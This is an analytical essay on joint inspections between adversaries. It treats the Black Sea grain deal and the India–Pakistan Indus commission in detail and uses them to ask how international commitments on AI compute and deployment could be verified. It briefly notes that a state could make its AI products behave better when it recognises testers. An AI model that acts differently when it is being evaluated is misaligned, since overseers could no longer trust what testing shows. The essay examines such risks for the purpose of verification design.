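# Joint inspection between wartime adversaries and the verification of AI commitments

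## Joint inspection and the AI promises it might check

In a joint inspection, one team that includes officials of opposing states checks a ship, a site or an activity. This can happen during a war. On 3 August 2022, about twenty Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors set out in two boats from Rumeli Feneri, a fishing port near the mouth of the Bosphorus, and boarded the *Razoni*, a freighter carrying Ukrainian corn to Lebanon. Two coast guard boats escorted the ship and a helicopter flew around it, according to Daily Sabah's *1st Ukraine grain ship cleared to sail to Lebanon after inspection*. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February. At five o'clock on the morning of the inspection, its forces had shelled the Ukrainian port city of Mykolaiv, according to the regional governor's account in the Los Angeles Times' *First ship with Ukrainian grain clears inspections in Turkey* (2022).

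The *Razoni* was the first commercial ship to leave Odesa under a deal that reopened three Ukrainian ports to grain exports. One inspector reached into the open hold and touched the corn, and the team questioned the crew about the voyage. The inspections were meant to ensure that ships leaving Ukraine carried only food and fertiliser, and that ships coming in carried no weapons. The Joint Coordination Centre, which ran the searches from Istanbul, reported in *Inspection of first commercial vessel under the Black Sea Grain Initiative completed* (2022) that crew and cargo matched the information it had received before the ship sailed. It said the search took three hours, while Turkey's defence ministry told the Associated Press (2022) that it took about 90 minutes. Gezer, Bashir and colleagues reported in *First Ukrainian grain shipment passes inspection in Istanbul* (2022) that Ukraine's infrastructure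 minister named the UN and Turkey, but not Russia, as his country's partners in the deal.

### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

The team aboard the *Razoni* carried out a small act of verification when it compared a declaration with what was in the hold. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are keeping an agreement. Monitoring is the information-gathering part, done through cameras, seismometers, satellites or people standing at a gate. A camera can record a truck leaving a factory, but somebody still has to decide whether that breaks the treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the word just as broadly, for any process by which states can assess each other's compliance,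 and includes monitoring in it.

Enforcement begins after a violation has been found. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has no power to punish anyone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that it refers apparent breaches to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes the same distinction for computer chips. The methods it reviews can detect a violation, but enforcement still requires investigators and penalties. Verification and enforcement sometimes overlap. A chip that blocks a forbidden calculation does both at once. Refusing inspection can also have consequences, since in nuclear non-proliferation other states can presume that a state that turns inspectors away is hiding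 a violation.

No verification system catches everything. UNIDIR proposes judging a system by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to act. This test is harder to pass between enemies. They need more checking than friends do, because even a small or accidental breach looks dangerous to them, but they also have the most to hide. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector who visits a base to look at nuclear weapons also learns about the base, including its weak points. Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq obstructed UN inspectors because it feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about its security apparatus to attack it.

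The usual remedy is managed access, meaning rules and physical measures that let inspectors check one fact while hiding others. A host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty or switch off certain computers during a visit. How well such measures work depends heavily on how narrow the fact is. Whether something is corn, for example, is a very narrow fact.

### Who inspects, and what they inspect

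The enemies inspected the *Razoni* together, but most arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union worked differently. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, each state sent its own inspectors to the other's sites, an arrangement called party-on-party inspection. In third-party inspection, neutral states or an international body carry out the inspections. Writers on AI most often use the IAEA as their model. Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and looks for an AI equivalent of each.

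The choice determines who learns what. Party-on-party inspection gives a state evidence that its own officers have seen, but it must admit the rival's officers to its own bases. A third party can keep most of what it sees to itself and report only a conclusion, but both sides have to trust it. In a joint team, each side sees the same evidence at the same time and can watch how the other side's people behave, which makes it harder to dispute afterwards what was in the hold. However, the work can stall whenever one side's officials stay away.

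States were slow to accept any of this for their weapons. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Washington and Moscow discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The treaty that took effect in 1963 therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could watch the other from outside. Until the INF Treaty, the only check on US–Soviet nuclear agreements was each state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known in treaty language as national technical means. The inspections that states would accept limited what they could agree on, and the same could easily happen with AI.

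Inspectors can look at an item, a flow, a place or conduct. One such item was the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned. It looked identical from outside to the SS-25, which the treaty did not ban. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. A flow is whatever passes a given point. Under the same treaty, inspectors lived beside missile factories and continuously watched what left the gate, a practice called portal monitoring. The grain searches combined the two, since each cargo was an item and the line of ships through the strait was a flow.

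A place is a site such as a missile base, where inspectors compare what they find with what the host has declared. Conduct is what people or machines do, such as an army's manoeuvres, which officers from another army may attend. Conduct is harder to inspect because it may leave nothing behind to count, so an inspector has to be there when it happens or trust a record of it.

### War, ceasefire and armed rivalry

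The historical cases can be ordered by how hostile the two sides were. The grain searches took place in open war, and India and Pakistan kept a system of river inspections through several wars. In Korea after 1953 and Bosnia after 1995, inspectors arrived after a ceasefire had stopped the fighting, when the armies still existed and still distrusted each other. The remaining cases involved armed rivals: the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, the missile treaties, and the Open Skies flights over each other's territory.

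The Cold War cases, such as the American inspections of Soviet missile bases in 1988, did not take place in wartime. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons and backed opposite sides in other countries' wars, but they were not at war with each other. Even so, hostility short of war could defeat an agreement. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting missile launchers and bombers, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

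The United States and China, the most likely parties to a serious agreement on AI, are armed rivals in this sense, so the Cold War precedents fit them best. The wartime cases show how much strain an inspection arrangement can bear, but in those cases the enemies inspected grain ships and rivers. The states that opened their missile bases were at peace. The inspection of the grain ship *Razoni* therefore does not show that states at war would let each other into their most valuable military or industrial sites. Advanced AI computing is much closer in sensitivity to a missile base than to a cargo of grain.

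### Compute commitments and deployment commitments

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. A training run is the long calculation that sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them as the model processes data. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Both use compute, which means specialised chips and the calculations they perform. At large scale, both happen in data centres, buildings that house thousands of chips with the power and cooling they need. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Satellite images of the building would not show whether the chips had spent those 90 days on one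 large training run, many small ones, or inference.

Proposals for AI agreements concentrate on compute because, as Harack and colleagues argue, chips are physical objects, whereas anyone with access can copy data, algorithms or weights. People can also count chips, though not completely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A few million chips without a clear owner is a large gap, because some tens of thousands are enough for a serious training run.

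A compute commitment is a promise about how many AI chips a state holds, where they are, or how large its training runs may be. For example, a state might promise to carry out no training run above an agreed number of operations, on the reasoning that the largest models are the most likely to show new and dangerous abilities. A state would want to check such a promise because a rival could break it inside a closed building and train a more capable model, while the state that kept its word fell behind. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. If the game repeats, cooperation can last as long as each player can tell when the other has cheated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the work of verifying a limit on training runs into finding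 the compute and then showing that known compute is not being used for a large run.

A deployment commitment is a promise about which AI models a state or its companies use, where, and for what purposes. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test how much each frontier model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must hold back large-scale use until they have dealt with any unmanageable risk. A rival's carelessness can directly hurt a state that follows the rule, because terrorists can use the rival's model to help them obtain weapons and attack that state. The state would then suffer the attack despite having slowed its own AI industry to prevent it.

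Trying out the rival's public products would not show whether it was keeping the rule. The rival government could secretly run an untested model for cyberattacks or disinformation. It might also recognise the testers and make its products behave better for them.

A state may have its own reasons to invite inspection. Harack and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that a nation about to acquire a decisive surprise-attack weapon might want to give it up in some believable way to keep a frightened enemy from striking first. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, applies this idea to computing and suggests that preventing a war might require credible evidence that civilian AI resources have not been turned to military use.

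Some of the older practice applies fairly directly to these promises. Existing chips can be treated as items, new chips as a flow, and data centres as places. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a single company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, so the flow is unusually narrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now, with the strongest precedent of any method it considers. It also warns that inspections take a great deal of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

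Training a model, however, is conduct, and so is using one. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* goes further and finds nothing in AI comparable to the neutron detector, because no accepted test reveals a harmful system before it does harm. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, judging that rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable today but would probably be verifiable after about five years of serious effort, including installing special hardware in data centres and building a facility that both sides had vetted. Their optimism is about what engineers could build if governments wanted it, and they acknowledge that the political will is missing.

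The historical cases are relevant to that ingredient because in each of them, governments with strong reasons to distrust each other agreed to let inspectors in. Which features of those arrangements let enemies inspect each other, and do they carry over to AI?

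## Grain ships in wartime: the Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul

After the invasion of February 2022, the Russian navy blockaded Ukraine's coast, and merchant ships stopped calling at its Black Sea ports. Farming had supplied 40 per cent of Ukraine's exports before the war. Rail was a poor substitute for shipping because Ukraine's track is wider than most of the European Union's, so freight had to change trains at the border. Crisis Group's *Who are the Winners in the Black Sea Grain Deal?* (2022) estimated that exporters could move at most a million tonnes of grain a month by land, a fifth of what they could ship by sea. Some 22 million tonnes were reportedly stuck in the country, in silos that farmers would soon need for the summer harvest.

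### A deal in separate pieces

About seven weeks into the war, David Harland, who directs a mediation organisation called the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, asked a senior Ukrainian official whether Russia might agree to let the grain out, and the official laughed. The Centre still took a concept note to the UN Secretary-General and to the head of the World Trade Organization, who urged African leaders to press Moscow. The UN set up two teams, one that worked with Turkey on rules for the ships and one that negotiated with Moscow about Russia's own agricultural exports. Harland thinks a statement by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, may have decided the matter in Moscow.

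On 22 July 2022, Russian and Ukrainian representatives in Istanbul signed parallel documents setting out the same mechanism, because a single accord between the two countries was, according to Crisis Group, politically impossible. Turkey signed as a party and the UN as a witness.

Russia also signed a memorandum with the UN Secretariat, which was meant to give it something in return for the grain deal. Western sanctions did not cover Russian food and fertiliser, but many banks, insurers and shipping companies avoided the trade. In the memorandum the UN promised to "endeavor to engage relevant authorities and the private sector" to remove such obstacles. The promise ran for three years, and the memorandum expressly created no rights or obligations in international law. The UN could not order a bank to handle a Russian payment. Crisis Group reported an implicit understanding that Moscow might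 feel less committed to the grain deal if its own exports did not reach the market.

Russia fired missiles at the port of Odesa the day after the signing. Its officials said they had agreed to spare only the port facilities that served the grain trade and had promised nothing that would hinder the war.

### What the text required

The UN's *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* has nine short clauses. Clause A created the Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul, under UN auspices, with one senior official and an agreed number of staff from each of Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN. Clause B put representatives of all four on the inspection teams. The teams' main task was to check ships going to or from the Ukrainian ports for unauthorised cargo and people.

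Under clause C, Ukraine kept control of its territorial waters, and the parties promised not to attack the ships or port facilities taking part. Ukraine could therefore keep the mines it had laid against a Russian landing, and its own pilots led ships through them. Clause D required every ship to register with the centre and use an agreed corridor. Clause E kept warships, military aircraft and drones at a distance from the corridor, which the parties monitored remotely.

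Clause F allowed any party to request an inspection if something suspicious happened aboard a ship in the corridor. This was a form of challenge inspection, which is triggered by a party's suspicion rather than by a schedule. The text did not define "suspicious", and GLOBSEC's *Black Sea Grain Initiative*, an early analysis from a think tank in Bratislava, predicted that this gap would cause trouble. Clause G required every ship to be searched in a harbour chosen by Turkey at the mouth of the strait. Clause H set a 120-day term that would renew automatically for the same period unless a party gave notice that it wanted to end or change the deal. Clause I protected the UN's legal immunities.

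Inspecting the ships in a Turkish harbour avoided much of the usual risk of admitting an enemy's inspectors, because Russian officials never had to enter Odesa, where they could have studied the port's defences. The deal covered three Ukrainian ports and no Russian ones, so the Ukrainian members of each team were helping to search their own country's trade.

### One ship's voyage

The Joint Coordination Centre's *Procedures for Merchant Vessels* set out the voyage in detail. The centre approved these rules on 6 August 2022, ten days after it opened. Its interim UN coordinator told the shipping industry that ships had to follow them to enter or leave the ports (Kenney, 2022).

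At least 44 hours before a ship reached Istanbul, its operator sent the Ukrainian port authorities a form listing the ship's owner, last port and planned cargo, and the name and nationality of each crew member. The authorities forwarded the form to the centre, where all the delegations had to agree before the ship could join.

The ship then anchored off the northern end of the Bosphorus, or in the Sea of Marmara to the south if the weather was bad, and waited for an inspection team. The rules prohibited all imports, so an inbound ship had to be empty, and inspectors looking for weapons only had to confirm that there was nothing in the holds. The crew opened the cargo hatches and machinery spaces and showed the team the ship's papers, including the log of liquid levels in its tanks. The team reported the ship as cleared or not cleared, and the centre reviewed the report before letting the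 ship sail.

The protected corridor across the open sea was 111 nautical miles long and three wide. Warships, military aircraft and drones had to stay at least ten nautical miles from any ship in the corridor. Each delegation told its own armed forces about the ship's movements and confirmed that units in the area knew about them. Ships had to cross between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m., when crews could see floating mines and gunners were less likely to misidentify a freighter. A Ukrainian pilot boarded at the edge of territorial waters and took the ship into port to load.

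Ukraine submitted each day's list of departures by noon the day before, and the centre replied by four o'clock. The loaded ship returned through the corridor to Turkey for a second search. Inspectors compared the cargo with the papers and looked for anything other than grain, approved foodstuffs or fertiliser, and for anyone aboard who was not on the crew list. If they cleared the ship, it continued through the Bosphorus to the cargo's buyer.

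Ismini Palla, a UN official at the centre, described the teams' routine in an interview with Ian Richards. The inspectors divided the work, spent hours together on board and then decided jointly whether to clear the ship. Inspectors from the UN's drugs and crime office calmed disagreements. A search could take as little as an hour if the ship was ready. The teams did not check whether a ship was properly insured or met other maritime rules, according to the UN's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

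The recorded violations are mostly poor navigation and bad paperwork. By mid-June 2023, after 1,940 voyages, the UN (2023) had noted about 70 occasions when a ship strayed from the corridor, often by a small distance. Tracking signals had dropped out on more than 400 voyages, in an area where reception was often unreliable, and the centre contacted the captain each time. The UN (2022) reported that in the first ten weeks inspectors abandoned more than 50 searches at the first attempt because ships were not ready, for reasons that included fumigated cargo and outdated documents. Neither update mentions weapons or stowaways. The searches may have deterred smuggling, or nobody may have planned to smuggle on these ships, and the inspection data are not enough to tell which.

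### Inspections and tonnage

The centre completed about four inspections a day in August 2022 and more than ten a day in September and October. The rate then fell, with small recoveries, until the deal expired. The figures below come from the UN's updates of June and July 2023. The last column shows each month's exports divided by the number of ships that left port.

| Month | Inbound inspections a day | Outbound inspections a day | Total a day | Exports (million tonnes) | Average cargo (tonnes) |
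|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.57 | 25,000 |
| September | 6.2 | 4.2 | 10.4 | 3.91 | 22,000 |
| October | 4.4 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 4.24 | 23,600 |
| November | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 2.61 | 30,700 |
| December | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 3.74 | 35,300 |
| January 2023 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 3.02 | 38,800 |
| February | 2.5 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.39 | 40,900 |
| March | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 3.93 | 44,700 |
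| April | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.79 | 43,500 |
| May | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.33 | 40,200 |
| June | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.02 | 53,200 |
| July (to the 14th) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 36,100 |

Ship Technology (2023) gives October's total as 10.7 because of rounding. According to the UN (2023), the rate in the first week of May 2023 was 2.9 a day, of which 1.5 were outbound.

Each loaded ship needed an outbound inspection before delivering its cargo, so the inspection rate capped exports. At October's rate of 6.3 a day, inspectors could release about 195 ships in a 31-day month, carrying 4.6 million tonnes at that month's average cargo per ship. At 1.5 a day, they could release about 46 ships, carrying 1.1 million tonnes at the same average.

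Shippers seem to have adapted by sending bigger ships. The average cargo almost doubled between October and March, so March exports were only 7 per cent below October's, even with roughly half as many inspections. But when inspections fell to about three a day in May, exports dropped by half in a month.

### Slow inspection as a veto

UN News' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* (2023) explains that the UN did not order more searches because the deal worked by consensus and "all parties have to agree on the tempo". The joint team could complete only as many inspections a day as the least willing delegation would carry out. A party could therefore slow the trade to a halt without rejecting a ship or formally breaking any clause. The text set no minimum rate of inspection and no deadline for a search, and it did not allow a ship to sail if the inspectors failed to turn up.

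A reluctant delegation could slow the process in several ways. It could refuse to register ships, and the UN counted eight days in the first half of June 2023 when the parties could not all agree on new registrations. It could dispute which ships to search next. The UN's *Note to Correspondents* attributes the lack of inspections on 11 April to the parties needing more time to agree on "operational priorities", and there were none from 1 to 4 June for much the same reason. It could also supply fewer inspectors or have them take longer on board. The centre had four or five inspection teams in October 2022 and two from late May 2023. The average search took 2 hours 12 minutes in February and 4 hours 12 minutes in July, according to the UN (2023). Each team completed a little over two inspections a day in October and about one in June. The drop in the number of teams and the drop in inspections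 per team contributed about equally to the overall decline in inspections.

Delay also hurt Ukraine much more than Russia, whose own grain ships did not pass through the centre. On 8 May, 26 ships carrying 1.16 million tonnes of food were sitting in Turkish waters, and by Ukraine's count another 62 were waiting to go and load.

Ukraine blamed Russia for the delays from early on. In October 2022 the maritime analyst Andrii Klymenko spoke of Russian sabotage and said ships were waiting 20 or 21 days for an inspection team (Media Center Ukraine, *Joint Coordination Center increases number of inspection groups*, 2022). The following summer, officials in Kyiv said that only 70 of 150 planned inspections had taken place between 1 June and 10 July because the Russians refused to carry out the rest (Ukrinform, *Since July, six vessels left Ukrainian seaports under grain deal*).

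Russia said the other side had not done its part. The grain deal covered exports of fertiliser, "including ammonia", but the pipeline that had carried Russian ammonia from Togliatti to the Ukrainian port of Yuzhny (also called Pivdennyi) before the war stayed shut. In Interfax's *UN says Russia limits registration of vessels under grain deal*, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Vershinin called the ammonia question part of the agreements and saw no reason for new conditions on restarting the pipeline. The UN (2023) announced on 1 June that Russia had told the centre it would limit registrations for Yuzhny for as long as no ammonia was exported. The port had handled more than a third of the deal's exports, and no ship had been allowed to go there since 29 April.

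The evidence for the autumn of 2022 is mixed. Queues grew while the teams were working faster than at any later time, and the UN attributed a nine-day average wait to high demand and unready ships. Lloyd's List's *Grain corridor requires 25 daily inspections to solve ship backlog* put the rate needed to clear the queue at more than double the actual rate. The UN coordinator, Amir Abdulla, proposed quicker, targeted checks, according to MarineLink's *Ukraine Grain Backlog Prompts UN Call for Faster Ship Checks*, but in November the parties renewed the deal on its original terms. The evidence from the spring of 2023 fits Ukraine's account much better. Dozens of ships were still waiting to load, the number of teams was falling, and Russia had openly made access to one of the ports conditional on one of its own demands.

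### Inspection without Russia

On 29 October 2022 Russia suspended its part in the deal, citing a drone attack on its Black Sea Fleet at Sevastopol. According to the UN (2022), the Russian delegation told the centre the next day that the suspension was "for an indefinite time", but that it would keep talking to the UN and Turkey and could handle urgent decisions remotely. There were then 97 loaded ships waiting for inspection around Istanbul. The UN and Turkey offered to search 40 ships in a day using ten teams without Russian inspectors. Ukraine accepted the plan, and the UN informed Russia of it.

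On 1 November, UN and Turkish inspectors completed 36 searches, more than three times October's daily average (UN, 2022). The comparison somewhat overstates the increase in speed, because twice as many teams as usual were planned and all the ships were outbound. Even so, it shows that a faster pace than October's was physically possible. The inspectors still sent their reports to both the Russian and the Ukrainian delegations.

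Keeping the ships moving was harder than continuing to inspect them. The UN (2022) reported that three ships passed through the corridor on 1 November, after the other three delegations had agreed and Russia had been told. The centre planned no movements for 2 November, and it called the arrangement "temporary and extraordinary". Neutral inspectors could replace Russian ones, but the ships still needed the Russian navy's promise not to attack, which no one else could give.

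Russia came back on 2 November after Ukraine gave written assurances that it would not use the corridor for military purposes. In December, the International Chamber of Shipping's *Inspection challenges at Black Sea Grain Corridor* noted that Russia was still threatening to leave if it judged that Ukraine was using the corridor that way.

### Renewals and expiry

The parties renewed the deal for 120 days in November 2022. When they renewed it again in March 2023, Ukraine said the extension was for 120 days and Russia said it was for 60, according to BlackSeaNews' *The grain corridor in the Black Sea in April-May 2023*. Clause H provided for extensions "for the same period", which supports Ukraine's reading, but it also let a party give notice that it wanted to modify the deal. In practice the shorter term applied, because no one could make a party stay if it intended to leave after 60 days.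 In May Russia agreed to another 60 days, which ran out on 17 July.

By then shipments had almost stopped. The centre had approved no new ships since 27 June and had inspected no inbound ones in July. Two days before the deadline, only one vessel, the *TQ Samsun*, was still loading, and 29 applications were still unapproved. In almost a year, ships had made 1,003 voyages out of the three ports, carrying 32.8 million tonnes of food but no ammonia. About half of the food was corn and a quarter was wheat.

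### Why the deal ended

Russia's unmet demands explain the timing well. It shortened the renewals and restricted a port over ammonia. It also set a deadline in May and listed obstacles to its exports that it wanted removed, according to gCaptain's *Black Sea Grain Deal Ship Inspections Halted as Russian Deadline Looms*. Harland, who helped design the deal, concedes that the UN's promises to Russia "were never really delivered on". The UN's *In focus* (2023), however, credited the memorandum with helping to raise Russian food and fertiliser exports and to lower freight and insurance rates. Both can be true, because Russia could sell more grain while still waiting for the ammonia pipeline. In early June there were reports of damage to the pipeline, which made that demand even harder to meet.

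It is less certain that meeting the demands would have kept Russia in the deal. Its agricultural exports grew by 7 per cent from 2023 to 2024, according to *Does Ukraine Need a New Black Sea Grain Initiative?* (Dodd, Glauber and Welsh, Center for Strategic and International Studies), so the obstacles it complained of were evidently not crippling. Russia also continued with the UN memorandum after leaving the deal that the memorandum was meant to balance. The last consultations took place in Geneva on 11 July 2025, according to the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD 2025). The demands may have been sincere and also partly a way to put pressure on Ukraine.

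The other explanation, that Ukraine had stopped needing the deal, better explains why the deal was not revived than why it expired. After July 2023 Ukraine opened its own shipping route along the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria, and its attacks on the Russian fleet made the blockade hard to enforce. Dodd and colleagues find that Ukraine increased its agricultural exports without Russia's cooperation. Kyiv therefore no longer had to make concessions for Russian permission, and by 2025 Russia wanted the arrangement back. But these changes came too late to have caused the expiry. Harland dates the breaking of the blockade to the second half of 2023, and dozens of ships were still applying to use the corridor in June. Russia, not Ukraine, also left the deal.

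Russia and Ukraine had run a joint body before. In 2014 their armed forces set up the Joint Centre for Control and Coordination in Donbas to support the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine. Officers from both armies took reports of shelling and arranged local pauses in the fighting so that crews could repair power and water lines. A separate civilian mission from the OSCE, a European security organisation, monitored the ceasefire. Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017, complaining that Ukraine was obstructing their work. GLOBSEC cited this history in 2022 when it warned that giving Russia a part in every decision in Istanbul created "a perfect opportunity to cause artificial delays". The grain centre had an advantage over the one in Donbas because the UN and Turkey were also members and could keep inspecting when Russia walked out, at least for a few days.

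### Attacks on shipping and the talks of 2026

Both sides now attack merchant ships. Russia has done so on and off throughout the war, but Ukraine's mass drone strikes on civilian vessels linked to Russia began only in 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Turkey Proposes an Expanded "Grain Initiative" to End Black Sea Strikes*. *Τουρκία* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, reports that at least 90 ships came under attack in August. Turkish companies trade with both countries, and at least 25 Turkish-owned vessels were hit between late June and mid-September, according to industry figures cited in Naharnet's *Turkey proposes Russia-Ukraine deal to end Black Sea shipping attacks* (2026).

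In September Turkey sent Ukraine and Russia a draft memorandum modelled on the grain deal. Ukraine would again have a protected route along the western side of the Black Sea. On its present route, ships must leave coastal states' waters for four or five miles, which the Turkish diplomat who described the draft called the risky part. Russian ships would get a route along the southern and eastern edges, partly through Turkish and Georgian waters. The 2022 deal protected only Ukraine's exports and gave Russia promises on other matters in return. The new draft would give both sides the same protection, and each could retaliate in kind if the other broke the deal.

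Published accounts of the draft describe safe routes but don't specify who, if anyone, would search the ships. A broader plan from the Turkish Agricultural Diplomacy Group, an independent body, includes ship registration and verification and would ban attacks on grain silos and terminals.

Both governments replied to Turkey, but differences remained. The Kremlin confirmed the exchanges on 22 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia confirms talks on Türkiye’s Black Sea shipping plan*. Turkey and the UN then arranged another round of talks on a Black Sea ceasefire, according to gCaptain's *Turkey and UN Broker New Talks on Russia-Ukraine Black Sea Truce* (2026). On 31 October, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky and Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan met in Istanbul and agreed to work on the corridor, as Xinhua's *Ukraine, Türkiye agree to work on Black Sea grain corridor*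 (2026) reported.

Russia is the main obstacle. Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, said in mid-November that Moscow was not interested in a temporary Black Sea agreement without a permanent peace treaty (Петров, 2026, *Турция ведет переговоры о возобновлении поставок зерна через Черное море*). The 2022 grain deal had been possible largely because it did not require peace first. Despite Russia's position, Turkey's UN ambassador, Ahmet Yıldız, told the Security Council on 23 November that Turkey was still developing a mechanism for safe passage (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye draws up plan to secure Black Sea shipping*).

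## River inspections by India and Pakistan through their wars

The grain searches in Istanbul lasted less than a year. India and Pakistan sent engineers to inspect each other's rivers, dams and canals for more than half a century, during which they fought three wars.

The arrangement goes back to the partition of British India in 1947, when the new border cut through a single irrigation network. India's irrigation minister, K. L. Rao, told the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (1965), that the headworks at Madhopur and Ferozepur, which diverted river water into canals, were in India, while some of the canals they fed were in Pakistan. The World Bank offered to mediate in 1951, and the two governments signed the Indus Waters Treaty in September 1960.

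### Dividing the rivers

The treaty gave India the three eastern rivers (the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi) and Pakistan the three western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). For a transition period of at least ten years, India had to keep supplying Pakistani canals from the eastern rivers while Pakistan built works to bring in replacement water from the western rivers. India also agreed to pay £62 million towards those works, in ten yearly instalments, into a fund run by the World Bank.

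The western rivers flow through Indian-administered territory before they reach Pakistan. The treaty lets India irrigate a limited area there and build hydroelectric plants. New plants are mostly "run-of-river", meaning they use the flow as it comes and store little water. The treaty restricts their design, including the position of the outlets and turbine intakes, the use of gates on the spillway and the height of the dam above the water, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026).

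Pakistan cares about these details because a bigger reservoir or a lower outlet gives India more control over when the water arrives, even if the yearly total stays the same. The permitted storage depends partly on how much electricity the designers expect a plant to generate and when, so an inflated forecast would justify a bigger reservoir. In May 2026 an arbitration court ruled that such forecasts must be "realistic, well-founded, and defensible".

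India must send Pakistan the design of a new plant at least six months before starting work in the river. Pakistan's commissioner, Shah (2024), explained to the same court that Pakistan then has three months to object and that silence counts as consent. The drawings show only what India plans to build, so Pakistani engineers need to visit the site to check the construction itself.

### The Permanent Indus Commission

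Article VIII of the treaty requires each government to appoint a commissioner for Indus waters, ordinarily a high-ranking engineer. The two commissioners form the Permanent Indus Commission, which must meet at least once a year, alternately in India and Pakistan, and report to both governments.

The commission must also make a general tour of the rivers every five years, and a prompt tour of particular works whenever either commissioner requests one. A requested tour is a challenge inspection, although the commissioner need not allege a violation. Officials of both countries travel together on these joint inspections, and no neutral party takes part. Between tours, the two countries exchange daily figures for river flows and water use, which India's Ministry of Water Resources says are due within three months of observation.

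The commission had made 118 tours by January 2019 (Daily Times, *Pakistani experts in New Delhi to inspect hydropower projects*, 2019). India had arranged 70 tours for the Pakistani side (Sharma, *India allows Pakistan to inspect Indus Basin*, 2019). Tours averaged about two a year until September 2014, then stopped for more than four years. The commission continued to meet, and it held its 118th meeting in New Delhi in May 2022 (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *118th Meeting of the Pakistan-India Permanent Indus Commission*, 2022).

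### The wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999

The 1965 war interrupted the commission's meetings. The commission met in Pakistan in May and June, but full-scale war in September disrupted communications between the two countries, though Pakistan sent one treaty notice to India through the World Bank. Four months after the ceasefire, the commission had still not met again. India was offering to host the next meeting in Delhi, as Singh (1966) wrote in *Letter dated 20 January 1966 from the Acting Permanent Representative of India*. There is no sign of an inspection tour in those months.

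The war also interrupted water deliveries. In *Letter dated 29 November 1965 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan*, Ali (1965) complained that India had cut off the Dipalpur Canal on 23 September, the day the ceasefire took effect and three weeks before deliveries were due to end. Pakistan had also received no water through the Central Bari Doab channels. India replied that heavy shelling of the Ferozepur headworks had made it difficult, and at times impossible, to regulate the flow, and that Pakistan had not submitted the seasonal order that the treaty required for the Central Bari Doab channels. Pakistan blamed the missing order on the breakdown in communications. "Fortunately Pakistan has not sent any indent", Rao told the Indian parliament, using the official word for an order, and so the Indian districts of Amritsar and Gurdaspur had the full benefit of the water.

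By 10 November, within seven weeks of the ceasefire, India had paid the sixth instalment into the World Bank's fund. Several members of parliament were furious. One wanted to suspend both the payments and the water, and another wanted to pay nothing until Pakistan released Indian ships. There were also allegations that Pakistan had used the fund to fortify the Ichhogil canal near Lahore, where Rao had seen the pillboxes himself. He answered that Pakistan had finished the canal before the treaty and with its own money, and that the World Bank paid the fund's foreign exchange directly to contractors.

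More broadly, he argued that India would hurt itself by defaulting. It had already paid about 500 million of the 830 million rupees it owed. Its irrigated area in the basin had nearly doubled since partition, from 4 million acres to 7.8 million, and it planned to reach 12 million. If India broke the treaty, Pakistan might reopen the whole division of the rivers.

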